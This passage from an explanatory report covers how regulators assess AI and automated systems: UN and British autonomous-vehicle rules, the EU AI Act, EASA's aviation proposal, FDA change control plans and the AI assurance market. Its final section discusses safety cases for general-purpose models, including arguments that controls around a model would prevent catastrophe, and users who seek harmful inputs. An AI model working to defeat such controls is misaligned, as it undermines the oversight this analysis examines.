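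Countries will use that freedom differently. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its regulations. Vorano (2026) reports in *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* that Canada will have to develop domestic rules within the new framework. China's representative described a national regulation based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

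The two agreements also differ in who judges the safety case. Under the 1958 agreement, an approval authority reviews the case before sale, and the other countries that apply the regulation recognise its approval. Replying to a question from Switzerland in January, the British representative said that the draft's requirements on an authority's competence would apply only to authorities that grant approvals, not to those that receive them. Recognising approvals avoids duplicated work, but a manufacturer could look for the least demanding authority. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so nobody would have to approve a safety case before sale unless the country changed its law.

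### Britain's observable behaviour

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. They judge what is safe using a statement of safety principles, which the Act requires them to write.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which proposed the scheme, compared three standards for how safe such a vehicle should be: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Some of the people consulted thought all three were too low. Parliament set the safety of careful and competent human drivers as the minimum for the principles, and added that road safety in Britain must improve overall.

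A careful driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose, for illustration, such people drive a tenth of all miles and crash five times as often per mile as careful drivers. The average crash rate is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 times the careful rate. A car that crashes 20% less than average still crashes 12% more than a careful driver, so it would meet the average-driver standard but not the careful-driver one. Published crash statistics describe the average, and nobody has a comparable record for careful drivers alone.

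The government consulted on a draft statement of principles until 9 September 2026. The draft is based on how a vehicle observably behaves and has no separate principle for explainability. An assessor can see whether a car leaves enough room for a cyclist without knowing what its network computed. This approach also works for end-to-end designs, which may have no intermediate outputs to explain, and it avoids rewarding a company for plausible explanations that do not reflect how its network reached a decision.

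Observation is least reliable for rare failures. If a detector fails only when low sun coincides with a wet road, an assessor may never see it happen, but one who understands the sensors and training data could work out where to look. After a crash, investigators also need to know the cause before they can tell whether a repair has removed it. The Tempe investigators could do this because the car had recorded its changing classifications. Leaving explainability out of the principles is therefore reasonable only if the authority can still demand records and technical information. The Act gives ministers powers to require information from companies.

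The authority also assesses the company responsible for the vehicle, which may be a carmaker, a software developer or a joint venture of the two. According to a UK government policy paper, the company must have a suitable reputation and financial standing. The Act makes it an offence to give false safety information or withhold relevant information, with a heavier penalty if the omission leads to a death or serious injury. This partly addresses the worry that safety cases contain only favourable evidence, because companies now have a legal reason to report unfavourable results too.

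### The EU AI Act and its safety components

The EU AI Act starts from the AI system instead of the vehicle. As adopted in 2024, it defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. Under the second condition, a learned controller that saves gas in a boiler counts as a safety component if a malfunction could make the boiler dangerous, even though the controller has no safety function.

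The EU AI Act classes an AI system as "high-risk" if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and existing EU law requires an independent assessment of that product. The Act separately lists uses that count as high-risk wherever they occur, including safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and event logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. The Act leaves the appropriate level of accuracy to technical standards.

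It is unusually explicit about access to the model. The independent assessor may see the training and test data, and may run its own tests if the developer's are inadequate. It may also demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. There is no general way to calculate a failure rate from the parameters, so this access is useful mainly because it allows more thorough tests.

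An amendment to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, July 2026). It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. When the European Commission proposed the delay in 2025, it said the necessary technical standards were not ready. Existing laws on medical devices, machinery and vehicles still apply in the meantime.

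The Act mostly does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but legislators must take its high-risk requirements into account when they write rules for those sectors. The sign detector on a taxiing aircraft could meet the Act's definition of a safety component, but its developers would deal with the aviation authority.

### Europe's aviation proposal

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. An NPA, or notice of proposed amendment, is a draft on which the industry can comment. NPA 2025-07 translates the AI Act's high-risk requirements into aviation terms and sets out general specifications, with acceptable ways of meeting them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to incorporate these into the rules for particular areas of aviation.

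The proposal builds on a 2024 concept paper in which EASA describes "learning assurance", a disciplined process for developing a learned component. The development team defines the operational design domain, shows that its data cover that domain, records how it trained the model and verifies the result on separate data. Learning assurance replaces tracing code to requirements.

EASA also treats explainability as a separate subject, unlike the draft British principles. Its concept paper distinguishes explanations for engineers and investigators from explanations for users. For the braking system, an engineer might need to know which images led to a missed sign, while the pilot needs only a clear alert in time to act. A requirement for explanations is easier to justify when it specifies who needs them and for what decision.

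The two approaches suit different amounts of evidence. Britain's authority can learn a good deal by watching a car drive through city traffic for weeks. An aviation authority that wants a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour cannot observe that rate in any feasible test, so it relies heavily on how carefully people built the system. But a careful process does not establish such a rate, and Pai's argument for adding probability limits to learned components also applies to EASA's approach.

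### Medical devices that change after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a device for a stated medical use, so the same neural network would need different evidence for each use. For example, software that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays may be acceptable for moving urgent cases to the front of a radiologist's queue, but not for sending patients home without a radiologist's review.

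In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, the FDA recommended that companies describe the model, how they collected and split their data, and how performance varies between patient groups. It also recommended that they explain how people will use the output and how the company will monitor performance after release. Companies do not have to follow such guidance if they meet the underlying legal requirements in another way.

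Companies bring most AI-enabled medical devices to the US market by showing that each is substantially equivalent, in safety and effectiveness, to a device already on sale. This does not show that the probability of failure is below a fixed limit, since the older device may never have been held to such a limit.

Most of the other regimes handle retraining by reassessing significant changes, but the FDA also lets a company request approval of future changes together with the original device. The company does this through a predetermined change control plan, under guidance first finalized in December 2024. The plan lists the intended changes, describes the methods for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the company can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

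How far performance can fall depends on which version each update is compared with. Suppose the X-ray software finds 90% of collapsed lungs, and the plan allows each update to be at most two percentage points worse than the version before it. After five updates, the software could find only 80% without breaking the rule. If the company has to compare every update with the original version, the figure cannot fall below 88%. Performance can decline in the same way between products, because a newly cleared device can become the comparison for the next one.

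### For and against outcome-based rules

An outcome-based rule states what a system must achieve and leaves the method to its developer, while a prescriptive rule specifies a design or a test. UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping, shows how precise a prescriptive rule can be. Its guidance defines a competent and careful driver numerically. When another car starts to cut in, this model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and another 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²).

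Suppose that the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car moves in front of it at 30 km/h. The gap closes at 8.33 metres per second. Before the model driver has matched the other car's speed, the gap shrinks by

8.33 × 1.15 + 4.5 + 2.4 = 16.5 metres,

where the three terms cover the reaction, the build-up of braking and full braking. If the gap is 20 metres at the start, the model driver avoids a crash, and the automated car must avoid one too. At 10 metres the model driver would also crash, so the rule does not count the collision as preventable.

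Anyone can repeat this calculation and get the same answer, but it covers only one manoeuvre. It would not reveal that the car fails to detect a pedestrian in fog, and a manufacturer could tune its software to the test. An outcome-based rule makes the manufacturer responsible for that failure too, even if no official anticipated it. Such a rule also remains usable when technology changes, whereas a minimum recall for a separate pedestrian detector would make no sense for an end-to-end network, which has no such detector.

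Supporters of the UN rules come from several groups. CLEPA, whose members sell competing technologies, values rules that do not favour one technology. The US licensing authorities' association, AAMVA (2026), also supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. In University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir argues that common rules will prevent fragmented approaches that have confused developers and made extra work for them.

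The strongest criticism came from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, which objected to a draft EU rule that allowed an audit to verify whether a vehicle would obey another country's traffic laws. ETSC called this insufficient and asked for tests in real traffic in that country, including a physical check that the vehicle recognises a border crossing and adapts. An audit can confirm that a company has a procedure for foreign road signs, but a road test is needed to show whether the vehicle can read them.

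The term "outcome-based" can also be misleading. Before release, an authority has no outcomes on the road to judge, so it examines arguments, procedures and test results. After release, data on deaths accumulate slowly. A fleet with twice the human death rate used in RAND's calculation would have about one death per 46 million miles. In-service monitoring must therefore count more frequent events, such as injuries and near misses, and it needs evidence that these events predict deaths.

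Without a numerical risk criterion, two competent authorities could read the same safety case and reach opposite decisions. The EU's existing regulation on fully automated vehicles offers a partial remedy. It keeps performance requirements and tests, and also requires manufacturers to provide documents showing the absence of unreasonable risk. It suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, though manufacturers may justify another measure. This criterion gives manufacturers and authorities a shared figure to discuss, but it cannot serve as a simple test before sale, because showing that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death.

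Combining fixed tests with outcome requirements is better than using either alone. Fixed tests set a good minimum for known dangers, such as a car cutting in, and an outcome requirement covers what the tests leave out. The authority then needs engineers who can challenge a safety case, and they cost more than staff who check test results. A country that adopts outcome-based rules without paying for that expertise will in effect let manufacturers decide whether their own systems are safe.

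### Assurance as a service

To an engineer, assurance is justified confidence in a particular claim, such as that the component fails to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. Policymakers often use the word for the work of checking and reporting, and for the businesses that sell that work. The UK government's *Introduction to AI Assurance* (February 2024) describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Its examples range from impact assessments and bias audits to formal verification.

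In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (November 2024), the UK government counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK and estimated that they contributed about £1 billion a year to the economy. It thought this could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035. Growth in the market does not by itself mean that anyone has better grounds for trusting a system.

An organisation can have assurance in the policy sense but little in the engineering sense. For example, a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is evidence that a company assigns responsibilities and reviews its risks. The certificate would be equally valid whether the company's sign detector missed 1% of images or 30%, so it does not give a buyer proof that the detector is safe.

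The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports too many problems may lose the next contract. The UK government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (September 2025) identifies problems with the quality of assurance, a shortage of skills, and auditors' limited access to information about the systems they assess. The government plans a consortium to develop professional standards, including a code of ethics, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

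Independent auditors can help counter the confirmation bias that Leveson described. For a safety-critical system, an audit report is useful if it states the exact claim, software version and operational design domain it covers, and explains what the auditor could inspect and what result would have counted as a failure. A regulator can then use the report as one piece of evidence in a safety case, which it could not do with a grade of the company's overall "trustworthiness".

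### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Some AI researchers want to use safety cases for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and software agents. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several kinds of argument, for instance that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, or that controls around it would prevent one. These safety cases can take the same form as those for a car or an aircraft, but they lack much of what makes those checkable. The sign detector has a bounded operational design domain, so a tester can draw 15,000 approaches at random from it. A general-purpose model may write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, and nobody has a list of those situations or their frequencies to sample from. Some users also deliberately search for inputs that cause harm, so a low failure rate in ordinary use may not last. Aviation has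 an agreed limit for each severity of failure, but general-purpose models have no equivalent, and the developer often both writes the case and decides whether it is good enough. A hospital that uses the same model only to draft discharge letters, with a doctor checking each one, can restore part of what is missing, because it can name the hazards, sample the letters and measure how many errors the doctor catches.
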